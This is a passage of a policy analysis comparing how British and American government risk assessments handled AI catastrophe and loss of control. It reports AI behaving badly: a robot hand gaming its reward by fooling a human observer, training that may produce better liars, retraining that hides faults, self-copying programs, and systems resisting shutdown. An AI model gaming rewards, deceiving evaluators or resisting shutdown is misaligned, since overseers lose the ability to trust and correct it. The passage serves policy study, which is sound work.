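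A method that leaves out probability works well for harms that are already under way, but it does not suit catastrophic loss of control, which has not happened. People disagree about whether it will, and the method cannot distinguish a remote possibility from a serious one.

The UK Government assessed chronic risks in three steps instead of scoring them. Officials first gathered published evidence and asked academics and other departments to challenge it. They then looked ahead, using existing government scenarios where possible and running workshops where there were none. Finally, they mapped which risks affected one another. GO-Science had published scenarios for AI, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, in April 2025. These included a superintelligence "wildcard" and a story about a system that might be deceiving its evaluators. The AI entry does not cite the scenarios or mention either idea.

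The analysis also explains how organisations can run the exercise themselves. Participants choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short stories in which the risks combine. They follow one story from a year ahead to 20 years or more, then decide what to change, continue and close down. The sample story combines AI with cyber security and skills shortages. In it, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, and companies try to hire more cyber defenders but cannot find enough.

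If a discussion becomes too utopian or dystopian, the guidance advises workshop leaders to ask what the downside or upside would be, because the future, like the present, "will most likely be a mix of appealing and disagreeable things". This is sensible advice for a hospital trust planning for an older population. But it assumes that nothing will end the mix, and a participant who raised human extinction would be asked for the upside. The same page also tells people to reject nothing as too improbable, so a determined group could still discuss extinction.

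### Four pages on AI

The AI entry, on pages 40 to 43, is about "cutting-edge frontier AI". In the opening definition, the UK Government warned that rapid progress might mean "outpacing safety measures", listed misuse and disruption to society and the economy as further challenges, and referred to "serious and novel security risks" that could emerge from AI. Those phrases are broad enough to cover loss of control, but the Government never explains them that way in the rest of the entry.

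Most of the evidence section is about harms that had already begun. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, and attackers can "poison" data to change what a system learns. The section also covers privacy, copyright, disinformation, fraud, energy use and images of child sexual abuse. It discusses public finances too, since fewer people pay income tax if businesses automate enough jobs.

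The entry's account of what AI can do, taken from GO-Science's paper of October 2023, was out of date on publication. It describes systems that can generate content, pass exams and create images from text. By the summer of 2025, the best models could also complete many hour-long software tasks, as the AI Security Institute's tests showed. The entry's headline statistic, that the computing power used to train AI doubles every three to four months, comes from a review published in 2023. At that rate, computing power would grow 8-fold to 16-fold each year, which suggests the entry needed a more recent description of what AI can do.

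GO-Science helped to write the Chronic Risks Analysis, but the analysis cites GO-Science's own 2023 paper only on exams and pictures, and not for that paper's ten paragraphs on existential risk. The terrorism entry cites the science department's discussion paper, from the same week in 2023, to support a statement about biological weapons. The analysis does not use the discussion paper's section on loss of control.

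Three mitigations follow: the AI Security Institute, a laboratory that brings AI into the health service, and a research partnership on AI security with universities, companies and the intelligence agencies. The health laboratory may be valuable, but it does little about the risks of frontier models.

The Chronic Risks Analysis predicted that, in the short term, AI-made disinformation would increase mistrust and open-source models could empower less sophisticated attackers. It listed the number of jobs lost and the possibility of an AI arms race between countries as longer-term uncertainties. It warned that such a race would make it harder to agree on managing the misuse of AI. In 2023, GO-Science had worried that poor cooperation between countries would also weaken oversight of misaligned systems.

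### Pathogens throughout, loss of control nowhere

AI-assisted biological weapons come up again and again in the UK Government analysis, usually in entries about something else:

- Terrorists could use AI to help design biological weapons.
- Frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons", according to the AI diagram.
- Someone could use AI to engineer a disease that attacks crops.
- Malicious actors could combine AI with engineering biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, to get round regulations and make weapons.
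- AI-enabled scientific tools could help people create new pathogens and toxins.
- A future AI system could search human biological data for ways to make a pathogen more dangerous.

The analysis does not estimate how likely any of these is or how many people might die. It comes closest to describing scale in the chapter that draws the risks together, where the authors wrote that someone could enhance an engineered pathogen "to overwhelm the UK's health infrastructure". That would be a catastrophe, but the sentence is about engineering biology and does not mention AI. The authors named the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons several times without assessing it.

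The Chronic Risks Analysis does not describe a loss-of-control scenario or discuss existential risk from AI anywhere in its 132 pages, including the cross-cutting chapter. It uses some terms common in discussions of AI risk, but "extinction" refers to animals and plants, and "misalignment" to the gap between workers' skills and those employers want.

Two of GO-Science's three routes to catastrophe appear in fragments. The entry on digital platforms says that power grids and traffic systems depend so heavily on them that disruption "can lead to catastrophic failures". This is close to the overreliance route, except that the systems are not AI. The entry on large technology companies says that their wealth helps them develop AI models and so "concentrates AI risk", which is the beginning of the single point of failure scenario. Readers would have no reason to connect the two entries unless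 they already knew the 2023 paper.

The final chapter ranks the risks by their connections. Challenges to international institutions directly affect the largest number of other risks, partly because countries that cannot cooperate struggle to regulate new technology. State threats have the most connections in total, including 11 to acute risks. The dominance of large technology companies affects 19 risks and vulnerabilities, while only two chronic risks affect it, so the UK Government concluded that this risk needs its own measures. AI is not in any of these rankings. The chapter mainly discusses it as a technology with benefits as well as risks, which could help scientists design new vaccines.

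Counting connections helps identify problems that make many others worse, but it is a poor way to find catastrophic risks because every connection counts the same. A link from AI to misinformation and a link from AI to a biological attack each add one to the total, though the attack could kill thousands of people. A risk whose only link is to something terrible would look unimportant.

### Two questions to ministers

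On 20 February 2026, a parliamentarian asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The security minister replied five days later but did not say whether it would (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He wrote that officials keep all the risks in the register under review to make sure they are the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning. He added that AI was already in the 2025 register as a chronic risk and in the Chronic Risks Analysis.

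The new information was about a third document, the science department's own AI risk register. According to Jarvis, it covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", from national security and defence to the economy and society. It includes loss-of-control scenarios. This is presumably the register that Michelle Donelan told the Lords a new team was developing in April 2024.

Jarvis's reply shows that somebody in government had turned loss of control into scenarios by February 2026, which rules out the explanation that the published documents omit it because nobody could. The scenarios may also have scores, since Donelan had promised that the department's register would be consistent with the NSRA. Jarvis did not say what the scenarios describe, how likely officials think they are or who would be in charge if one happened.

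A departmental register also reaches fewer people. Councils, hospitals, charities and power companies use the national register to plan for emergencies. If the loss-of-control scenarios stay inside one department, a hospital manager cannot use them to check whether the hospital's backup systems would survive, and outside experts cannot challenge their assumptions.

A second question from the same day was about how the science department coordinated preparations across government for loss of control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied on 5 March that many experts took the possibility seriously. He described the AI Security Institute's research on capabilities that could help AI evade human control and on models' tendency to misbehave. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £27 million for research into systems that do what people want.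 He added that the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps.

The question was about being ready for a loss of control, but all of this is relevant to preventing one. Narayan named no committee, lead official, exercise or emergency plan, and he did not mention his own department's AI risk register. In July 2025 RAND had recommended plans for containing an incident, and Narayan's answer gives no sign that the government had made any. Ministers may have plans they prefer to keep secret, as they do for other threats, but he could easily have said which department was responsible.

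The UK Government published the *National Risk Register 2026*, the edition Jarvis had been asked about, on 14 July 2026, with a short guide for readers new to the subject.

### Whether to score it

The best reason to give loss of control a scored entry is that an entry brings an owner and a plan. A lead department has to write down what would happen, and responders can then work out what they would need. Narayan's reply suggests that this was still missing in March 2026. Some of the gaps would be specific to AI. If AI agents were spreading through a cloud company's computers, someone would need the authority to order a shutdown that might also take hospitals and banks offline, whereas in a flood it is already clear who closes the road.

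A published score would also be easier to challenge. GO-Science reported what "many experts" thought, and the Lords wrote that a catastrophe was "not likely within three years", but both statements are hard to prove wrong. A department that wrote "between 0.2% and 1% over five years" would have to defend the figure, and critics could point to the assumption they rejected.

Opponents can reply that the figure would be made up. The worked example shows how easily the score changes, and Angela McLean told the Lords in 2023 that nobody had an engineer's description of the route from current AI to a catastrophe. Because a number in an official table looks like a measurement, ministers might quote it for years without remembering how little evidence supported it.

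This objection is serious, but officials already score events with no reliable record. For a type of terrorist attack that nobody has attempted, they rely on judgements about intent and capability. The same method could cover loss of control, but with less confidence than for almost any other risk in the register, because judging what an AI system would try to do is a much newer skill.

Planners may not need a separate entry. A hospital without electricity faces much the same problems whether the cause is a storm, a hostile state or an AI system, so good plans for power cuts and cyber attacks would help in all three cases. This argument is strong for the first few days but weaker for recovery, because an AI system that resisted removal might undo engineers' repairs.

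The case against listing human extinction in the register is close to conclusive. The register exists to help people respond to emergencies and recover from them, and after extinction nobody would be left to do either. That risk calls for prevention, and a list of emergencies is the wrong place to decide how much prevention to fund.

In December 2021, a House of Lords committee on risk planning criticised the secrecy of the process behind the register and the two-year window that officials then used for every risk, though AI was not its main subject. The Cabinet Office later extended the window to five years for accidents and natural hazards. The longer window helps with AI, since much of the concern is about systems that developers have not yet built, but it would still exclude a danger that most experts expected in the 2030s.

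In July 2024, the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because planners had relied too heavily on a single reasonable worst case, an outbreak of influenza. It recommended that planners assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk, and that they consider long-term risks and their interactions as well as immediate ones. The Chronic Risks Analysis meets part of the second recommendation.

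Scoring a range of scenarios separately would suit AI particularly well. With a single loss-of-control scenario, officials would have to choose between a modest one and an apocalyptic one, and many experts would find either choice absurd. A mild scenario might have AI agents break out of a test and disrupt one company for a week. Assessors could base their estimate on at least one real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A scenario in which agents shut down hospitals would get a lower likelihood and a much wider margin of error. Experts might agree fairly closely on the likelihood of the mildest scenario even if they could never agree on the worst, and emergency planners could begin with the mildest.

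## Catastrophe and national risk assessments outside the United Kingdom

British officials classified AI as a chronic risk, so they never had to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. In the United States, Congress created a legal category for catastrophes of any cause in 2022 and required officials to assess how likely the worst events were over the next 30 years. The resulting assessment had a chapter on AI, alongside nuclear war and asteroids, but gave no numerical estimate of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

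### The Act of 2022

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) in June 2022. The bill's original text would have created an interagency committee. The president would have had to set up the committee and send a risk assessment to Congress, according to the summary on ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022).

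Congress passed a revised version that December as part of a much larger defence law. It gave the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who had to coordinate with 16 sets of officials, including the director of OSTP. The secretary got no new authority except to coordinate, and was probably in a weaker position to get something from the Pentagon than a presidential committee would have been.

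The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* contains four definitions that matter here:

- Existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction".
- Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation "at the global scale".
- A global catastrophic or existential threat is one that could destroy critical infrastructure, make it fail systemically, or significantly harm civilisation.
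- A catastrophic incident is a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage, evacuations or disruption "in an area".

The first definition is narrower than GO-Science's, which also covered societal collapse. If every government on Earth fell and a tenth of the population survived, the event would be existential under GO-Science's definition and catastrophic under American law. The last definition is much broader than the others, and a severe enough hurricane could meet it. The emergency plans the Act requires use this last definition, so Congress asked for plans covering a far larger class of events than the assessment covers.

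The Act does not mention AI. Its examples of threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The president signed it on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so the drafters are very unlikely to have had chatbots in mind. But the word "accidental" proved useful because it covers unintended harm, which the British threat assessment of October 2023 left out.

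The U.S. Code requires each report to Congress to include expert estimates of total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. Each report must also analyse the most worrying individual threats, list others "that may have very low likelihood", and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years. The reports would therefore cover a danger in the 2030s that was too distant for the British register.

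The law requires officials to estimate an individual threat only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but it makes no such exception for the total risk from all six threats. If one threat has no estimate, officials cannot calculate the total.

### Six hazards in one report

The US Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked for help from a research centre that RAND runs for the department. The centre's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), has 19 authors, two of whom, Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop, were responsible for AI. The first report to Congress was due in December 2023. RAND announced the assessment in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, a newsletter dated 31 October 2024, some ten months after that deadline.

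The Department of Homeland Security commissioned and paid for the assessment, but the results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy". Like the GO-Science paper, it is a document that a government requested but did not adopt. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, wrote that the department had published it, which may overstate its official standing.

The RAND team took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. For each hazard, they searched research databases and summarised the unclassified literature. The table gives the main results.

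| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Trend over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, according to the authors' table; too uncertain to judge, according to their text |
| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Increasing |
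| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for tipping points | Increasing |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, weaker on when and on global effects | Constant |

A reader can work out the 30-year figures that Congress wanted for volcanoes and asteroids. An eruption of the largest kind has about a 0.2% chance in that time, and a globally devastating impact has about one chance in 330,000. Willis and colleagues thought these were the only two hazards whose likelihood anyone could estimate reliably. Their list of tasks leaves out the total risk across all hazards, and in their key findings they describe only its direction, saying that global catastrophic risk has been rising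 and will probably continue to rise.

The two statements about the AI trend are hard to reconcile. One sentence in the conclusion can be read as saying that the risk is rising by an unknown amount, but another sets AI apart from the three hazards that are getting worse. A planner who looked only at the table would treat AI like nuclear war, but would not know what to do after reading the text.

### Why AI has no number

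Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. The first was a lack of evidence, since AI is new, supervolcanoes erupt rarely, and the processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. Structured questioning of experts can sometimes fill such gaps, but the team expected it to help little with very new risks. The second was that a single scale would hide more than it showed. Multiplying probability by consequence makes an asteroid comparable with an arms race, even though the two arise in completely different ways and call for different action.

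They called AI risk "deeply uncertain", a technical term for cases where analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, which model describes the problem, which probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. All three are in dispute for AI.

The team instead chose to describe the process that leads to each disaster. Such a description shows which steps people understand and which they do not, and it suggests where someone could intervene. It is also the kind of engineer's description that Angela McLean had found missing. It is less clear whether the team managed to supply one for AI.

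They did have some figures. Surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2019 and 2022 gave median estimates of 5%, 2% and 5% for the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. In another study, 80 people, including 32 with AI expertise, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%.

The last figure is the closest to what Congress had asked for, because its date is near the end of the 30-year period. Spread evenly over the years, it comes to nearly 1% in any five-year period, almost 200 times the threshold for entry to the British register. It may well be too high, since many of the 80 had studied existential risk and people tend to study dangers they take seriously. It is still an expert estimate, which is what the Act called for.

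Willis and colleagues reported the surveys deep in the AI chapter but left them out of the summary table. For nuclear war, the summary gives the full range of published estimates, from negligible to over 80%. That range is nearly uninformative about the risk, but it does show how far apart the experts are. The phrase "deeply uncertain" does not, because it could describe a dispute between 1% and 2% or one between zero and 50%.

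### AI as an accelerant

Willis and colleagues mostly treated AI as a driver of the other hazards, and their report compares it to petrol on a fire. They did so because software, unlike an asteroid or a virus, has to work through something else to do physical damage. A malicious person could use AI, or AI could influence an important system in a way that does not match what people want.

The account of the second way uses small examples well. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to pick up a ball and rewarded it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which was easier and looked the same to the observer. Punishing a system for lying has a similar flaw, because the trainer can punish only the lies that someone catches. Early studies suggested that such training might produce a system that is better at lying, and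 that retraining can hide a fault without removing it.

They then went through the hazards one at a time, with uneven results.

The team examined nuclear war most carefully. In the simplest scenario, which the team considered the least likely, a badly designed system inside the command network launches a weapon by mistake. The team thought it much more likely that a system would wrongly report an incoming strike and a leader would order retaliation. A country might also trust its sensors and AI so much that it tried to destroy an enemy's missiles in a first strike. The team gave no probabilities, but it described the steps and ranked two of the routes. That is enough for a government to decide to put more effort into checking warnings than into guarding against an unintended launch. The scenario counts as admitted under the test used for the British papers.

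The passage on pandemics is weaker. Its main evidence is an experiment in which chemists changed a drug-discovery program to reward toxicity, after which it proposed new molecules for chemical weapons. The experiment shows that a tool for making medicine can also design poisons, but it is little evidence about engineered viruses, because nerve agents do not spread from person to person. The passage also cites a study in which a language model suggested a cover story for obtaining a pandemic agent, and notes that someone would still have to make the substance, which is difficult.

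A few months earlier, the Department of Homeland Security's own weapons office had been more willing to call the danger new. It warned that wide access to AI "may create novel risks to the homeland", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

Willis and colleagues contradicted themselves on the environment. They found "simply inadequate evidence" that AI's effect on existing problems would lead to global catastrophe within 30 years. A few pages later, they wrote that AI is about as likely to be used in ways that cause a global environmental catastrophe as people are to cause one anyway, "which seems high as it is". If the later statement is right, the earlier finding needs an exception for environmental problems.

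The last group of harms involves markets, governments and infrastructure. The team's financial example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in a day in 2012 because of a fault in new software. The loss was disastrous for the firm but trivial for the world, and the team noted that a global catastrophe would require many firms to fail together. It thought the outcome would depend more on how fragile and connected the systems were than on any revolutionary ability in the AI. GO-Science had described much the same danger, calling it overreliance.

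### Human disempowerment

Willis and colleagues began their section on losing control of AI with *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*, then gave a fair summary of the familiar argument that a system could become too capable for people to stop.

They judged the chance of this over a century to be unknowable. For the Act's 30-year period, they found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur" and described the published scenarios as thought exercises.

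This is a stronger statement than GO-Science's, which had found insufficient evidence to rule the danger out. The two statements are compatible, because weak evidence can neither establish a risk nor exclude it. But they place the burden of proof differently, and a minister who read one and a cabinet secretary who read the other would get opposite impressions.

The support for the American version is thin. One of the footnote's two references is about whether AI systems are conscious, which has little bearing on the question. The other is about whether the sudden jumps in ability that some researchers had reported in language models were real. It is relevant to how predictable progress is, but it doesn't show that progress will stop short of a dangerous level, which smooth progress could also reach.

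The section ends with questions about what a very capable system would have to do to cause a global catastrophe, and what the consequences would be. These are the right questions, and describing processes was the right method for answering them. GO-Science had sketched three routes a year earlier, and the AI chapter itself covers many of the parts, including systems that game their rewards, retraining that hides faults, and programs that copy themselves faster than anyone can delete them. But it does not combine them into a scenario like the one developed for nuclear war. The chapter's verdict on loss of control is hedged because it does not trace the steps that would lead there.

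In 2024 it was reasonable to treat unprompted misbehaviour by AI as confined to laboratory demonstrations. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 belongs to the class of "accidental" threats that Congress had written into the law, so anyone revising the chapter could no longer treat that class as empty. The break-in fell far short of human disempowerment, and it does not show that disempowerment will happen within 30 years.

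### A plan for every hazard but one

The RAND team sorted possible responses into four groups, from preventing a disaster to recovering from it. For AI, prevention included developing safer systems, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, and being able to reverse changes that go wrong. The team also listed a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist, but did not recommend one.

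The assessment left blank its entry on reducing the severity of an AI catastrophe and marked response and recovery "not applicable", on the grounds that nobody knew what the catastrophe would look like. It had entries in both places for every other hazard, including untested proposals to catch supervolcano ash in tents in the stratosphere.

It is true that nobody can write a detailed plan for an event nobody can describe. But the Act did not require one. It calls for a strategy to feed and protect civilians after a catastrophic incident of any kind, and the U.S. Code tells planners what to assume:

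- several layers of critical infrastructure are down, possibly including power, water, transport, communications and health care;
- state and local governments are badly affected or barely working;
- the armed forces are busy elsewhere or cannot help much.

Plans built on those assumptions would help no matter what caused the damage, so a good deal of response and recovery planning also applied to AI.

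The team recommends that countries develop plans when assessments are "supported with adequate evidence". AI had the poorest evidence of any hazard in the report, so countries that followed this advice literally would plan for AI last. The team also recommends that planners adapt to uncertainties that research cannot resolve, which seems to suit AI better because the technology may change faster than anyone can study it.

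### What the government did next

Under the Act, officials first add the civilian strategy to federal emergency plans. FEMA then tests it in an exercise within a year, and the department reports to Congress within another year. But the U.S. Code gives no date for the first step, and the later deadlines start only when the strategy is in place, so the department would miss no deadline if it never wrote the strategy.

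The next administration started a separate process in March 2025, when President Trump signed the White House order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). The order moved more responsibility for emergencies to states, local governments and individuals. It called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days and a National Risk Register within 240 days, or by mid-November. Its examples of risks are cyber attacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather, and it does not mention AI or the 2022 Act.

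The United States could have used a risk register to score an AI catastrophe, but the wording of the order makes this harder.

The register must cover "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and the people who use it. This includes floods, terrorist attacks and AI-assisted attacks, but an AI system that shuts down a power grid while pursuing a badly chosen goal is neither natural nor malign. The 2022 Act had explicitly covered accidents. Officials could interpret the order broadly, and would presumably want to include ordinary industrial accidents, but the text does not require them to.

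The order also requires the register to quantify each risk, so that the figures can guide intelligence work, investment and federal budgets. The RAND team had declined to do something close to this for AI, so officials would have to reject the team's reasoning, use the surveys it distrusted, or leave AI out. The order requires the national security adviser to publish the strategy but only to coordinate the register's development, so outsiders may be unable to find out which option officials chose.

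The White House order also directs officials to "move away from an all-hazards approach", meaning plans that work whatever the cause, in favor of plans based on specific, assessed risks. This may save money on floods and hurricanes, but it removes a protection against AI disasters that nobody has yet described, because only general-purpose plans cover those.

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) appeared in June 2026, a year after the order's deadline. Trump wrote in the foreword that "no adversary or danger" should be able to hold America at risk. The White House's announcement (2026) emphasized adversaries and described the aim as a "risk-informed" posture.

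The Act requires FEMA to lead any exercise. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, more than 4,300 employees left FEMA in the 2025 fiscal year, 55% more than the year before. The agency also withdrew its strategic plan in 2025 without replacing it. An exercise that assumes power, water and local government all fail together would be demanding even for a fully staffed agency.

The Act requires a new assessment only every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033, counting from the original deadline. That interval is better suited to volcanic risk than to AI risk, but the department can do an assessment sooner.

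## Why catastrophic scenarios were admitted, hedged or excluded

Advisers usually at least mentioned AI-assisted weapons in the official documents of 2023 to 2025, and several described the steps an attacker would have to take. They were much less consistent about loss of control. GO-Science hedged on it in October 2023, Bengio's reviewers gave a conditional judgement in January 2025, and the officials who compiled the British risk registers left it out of both editions.

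Eight factors could explain why advisers admitted, hedged or excluded catastrophic scenarios: method, remit, time horizon, choice of experts, political sponsorship, departmental ownership, secrecy, and the evidence available at the time. These factors overlap, and there are too few documents to separate them statistically. Three comparisons partly avoid this problem because something important stayed the same in each.

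### The same office with different instruments

GO-Science wrote about AI in a foresight paper in 2023 and, with the Cabinet Office, in the Chronic Risks Analysis in 2025. Angela McLean was chief scientific adviser both times. The 2023 paper described three routes to an existential catastrophe, but the Chronic Risks Analysis did not mention loss of control. Evidence about the danger had grown in between, so the later document should have covered it in more detail if evidence had determined what was included.

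The Cabinet Office was also now a co-author, Labour had replaced the Conservatives, and the intended readers were emergency planners and businesses instead of summit delegates. AI, the whole subject in 2023, was now one of 26 risks that shared a template. Each entry starts with a definition and the current evidence, which suits harms that people can already observe. Officials could still have put loss of control under longer-term uncertainties, where they listed job losses and an arms race. They labelled many of their lists as examples, so the omission does not prove that they thought the danger was unreal.

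In June 2026 the Government Office for Science returned to using scenarios, under the same governing party that had published the analysis, and warned more strongly about existential harm than it had in 2023. Existential harm was therefore left out when the office stopped using scenarios and included again when it resumed them. A change of government cannot easily explain this pattern. The change of method may not be the only cause, however, because the evidence had grown again by 2026 and the AI Security Institute helped write the new scenarios.

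### The same register under different governments

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* came out under Sunak, and the next edition came out six months after Labour took office. Both state in the same words that advances in AI have implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", with misinformation and lost competitiveness as examples. Neither edition has an entry for AI among its acute risks.

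Ministers changed how they presented AI. The UK Government foreword of 2023 named it among the technologies transforming the world, and a box in the document advertised the coming safety summit. Pat McFadden's foreword to the 2025 edition does not mention AI, and the box has been removed. The UK Government listed 11 changes to individual entries since 2023, on subjects such as wildfires and gas supply, but none concerned AI.

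The 2023 edition of the register reproduced a classified assessment that officials had completed in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year, so timing could explain the first omission. By 2025 officials could add a risk whenever their evidence changed, so that explanation no longer applied.

A general rule about chronic risks explains AI's omission from the risk register better than any particular attitude to AI. Owen (2023) reported in *Climate change dropped from government risk register* that the Cabinet Office left out climate change, organised crime and antimicrobial resistance at the same time. In October 2025 a parliamentarian asked how the register took account of climate tipping points, which, like loss of control, are abrupt, possibly enormous and very hard to date. Jarvis (2025) replied in *Climate Change* that the register covers discrete emergencies "likely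 to occur over the next two-five years". The following February, his answer to a question about loss of control repeated word for word a sentence from that reply about keeping all risks under review.

### The same country under different administrations

The American comparison is the weakest, because the Biden and Trump administrations did not issue versions of the same document. President Biden's October 2023 order referred explicitly to models that could evade human control. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and his administration's July 2025 action plan kept the concern about weapons but left loss of control implicit.

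Officials wrote about loss of control differently after the change of president, but biological weapons stayed on the agenda. The 2025 plan was also a strategy for winning the AI race, written by political appointees, whereas most of the 2024 documents were assessments by advisory committees, career officials and contracted researchers. Evidence on biological misuse had become stronger by mid-2025, which could explain why the concern about weapons survived.

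Official views also varied widely within 2024. Homeland Security's weapons office described how AI could help someone make a biological weapon, while NAIAC called the evidence for catastrophic risks largely speculative. Both advised the same administration, so its politics cannot explain the difference.

### Method, remit and time horizon

Officials must give every entry in a risk register a likelihood, which could explain why they left out loss of control, a danger whose likelihood nobody can estimate. But in both 2023 and 2025 the UK Government gave a nuclear miscalculation between other countries a likelihood of 5–25%, although no country has ever started a nuclear war by mistake. Assessors do have false alarms to reason from in that case. The Chronic Risks Analysis is stronger evidence against this explanation, because it did not need likelihoods and still left out loss of control.

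The remit explains more of how advisers treated catastrophic scenarios. PCAST and the European Commission's scientific advisers were both answering a question about using AI in research, and neither assessed catastrophe. Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) distinguishes a science arbiter, who answers a decision-maker's factual questions, from an honest broker, who clarifies or widens the range of policy options. An arbiter would be expected to address catastrophe only when asked, which is consistent with PCAST's silence on it.

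McLean told the Lords that her office's 2023 paper was honest brokerage, but by Pielke's definition it only partly qualifies. The paper states "Nor is this a policy paper", and it briefly lists possible safeguards without developing them into policies that a minister could choose between.

Advisers did not always answer a question just because it was in their remit. Congress had included progress towards artificial general intelligence in NAIAC's remit, but the committee said almost nothing about loss of control in 2024. Congress also asked for 30-year estimates of total catastrophic and existential risk, and RAND's researchers declined to give one for AI.

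If time horizons decided the matter, officials who looked further ahead should have written more about loss of control.

| Assessment | How far ahead | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| UK government threat assessment, 2023 | About 18 months | Excluded |
| UK risk registers, 2023 and 2025 | Two or five years | Excluded |
| GO-Science scenarios, 2026 | About four years | Hedged, in more detail than in 2023 |
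| GO-Science paper, 2023 | About seven years | Hedged |
| RAND assessment, 2024 | 30 years | Hedged |
| Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | No fixed limit | Excluded |

The two shortest time windows fit the prediction, and the 2025 limit probably kept more speculative dangers out of the threat assessment. The pattern does not hold for the longer windows, since the analysis with no fixed limit omitted loss of control and the scenarios extending only four years ahead described it most fully.

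### Experts, sponsors and owners

The best evidence that the choice of experts matters comes from NAIAC, whose findings became more sceptical after it heard from more sceptical witnesses. GO-Science fits this explanation less well, because it consulted several safety organisations and still reported that many experts thought the risk very unlikely.

It is also hard to say how a different choice of experts would have changed the result. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, whom GO-Science had consulted, wanted officials to bring in more academics who specialise in language technology and more with social science experience, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. Sanjay Modgil of King's College London thought the government had concentrated on recruiting technologists and should add philosophers and political scientists. More language researchers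 might well have made the paper more sceptical about extinction, but some philosophers have argued for taking the risk of extinction very seriously.

Political sponsorship seems to explain only part of how these documents treated catastrophic risk. Sunak wanted a summit on frontier AI, and three papers about its dangers appeared the week before it. Without him, GO-Science would probably not have written ten paragraphs on existential risk that October. But his officials wrote about the risks less dramatically than he spoke about them, and his government's risk register, published less than three months earlier, had no entry for an AI catastrophe.

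A more practical reason is that someone has to write each scenario and plan for it, so dangers that a department already handles should be admitted more easily. Departments were responsible for biological attacks and hacking long before ChatGPT, and AI-assisted versions of both appear throughout the record. Loss of control had no obvious owner. But Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that the science department's own register included loss-of-control scenarios, so by then a department had at least begun describing them.

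The risk could also lack an owner because it has no entry in the register. In its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government describes internal plans for each catastrophic risk that divide the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department. A risk outside the register would not automatically get such a plan. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which now requires whoever is responsible for an acute risk to show how AI and other chronic risks could make it worse. Officials who plan for power cuts could use that rule to consider an AI system that resists shutdown, if they think of that scenario.

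If scenarios were left out for secrecy, classified documents should contain more than public ones. Some of the record fits this explanation. The science department has not published its register, and the chronic risks assessment was classified in January 2025, six months before the public version came out. But officials openly discussed AI-designed pathogens, which are more sensitive than a general account of how people might lose control of a machine. Secrecy therefore explains missing scores and details better than it explains why a whole subject is missing.

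### The evidence, and the authority of advisers

In 2023 and 2024, the evidence on misuse was better than the evidence on loss of control because misuse is easier to test. This probably explains most of the difference in how advisers treated the two dangers, but it explains changes over time much less well. Bengio's reviewers wrote more about loss of control as experiments accumulated, while the sentence in the British register stayed the same from August 2023 to January 2025.

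Officials do add risks to the register in response to incidents. The UK Government guide attributes a new entry on "digital resilience failure" to lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024, and a new entry on cyber attacks against the water supply to reported attacks on that sector. If officials do the same with AI, they will add loss of control after an incident. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 almost certainly came too late to influence an edition published that month. Waiting for incidents is a reasonable way to keep the list realistic, but it works badly for a danger whose first serious instance might itself be catastrophic.

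Sheila Jasanoff gave a different account of how advisers handle weak evidence in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to American regulators. She argued that advisers negotiate the boundary between science and policy rather than finding it ready-made, and that they keep their authority partly by persuading others that they have stayed on the scientific side. Her account implies that AI advisers will distance themselves from a contested estimate even when they have one.

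RAND's researchers left the survey estimates of an AI catastrophe out of their summary table, and GO-Science attributed the view that existential risk was very unlikely to "many experts". Bengio's team did give a judgement in its own name, though a conditional one.

### How people read "highly unlikely"

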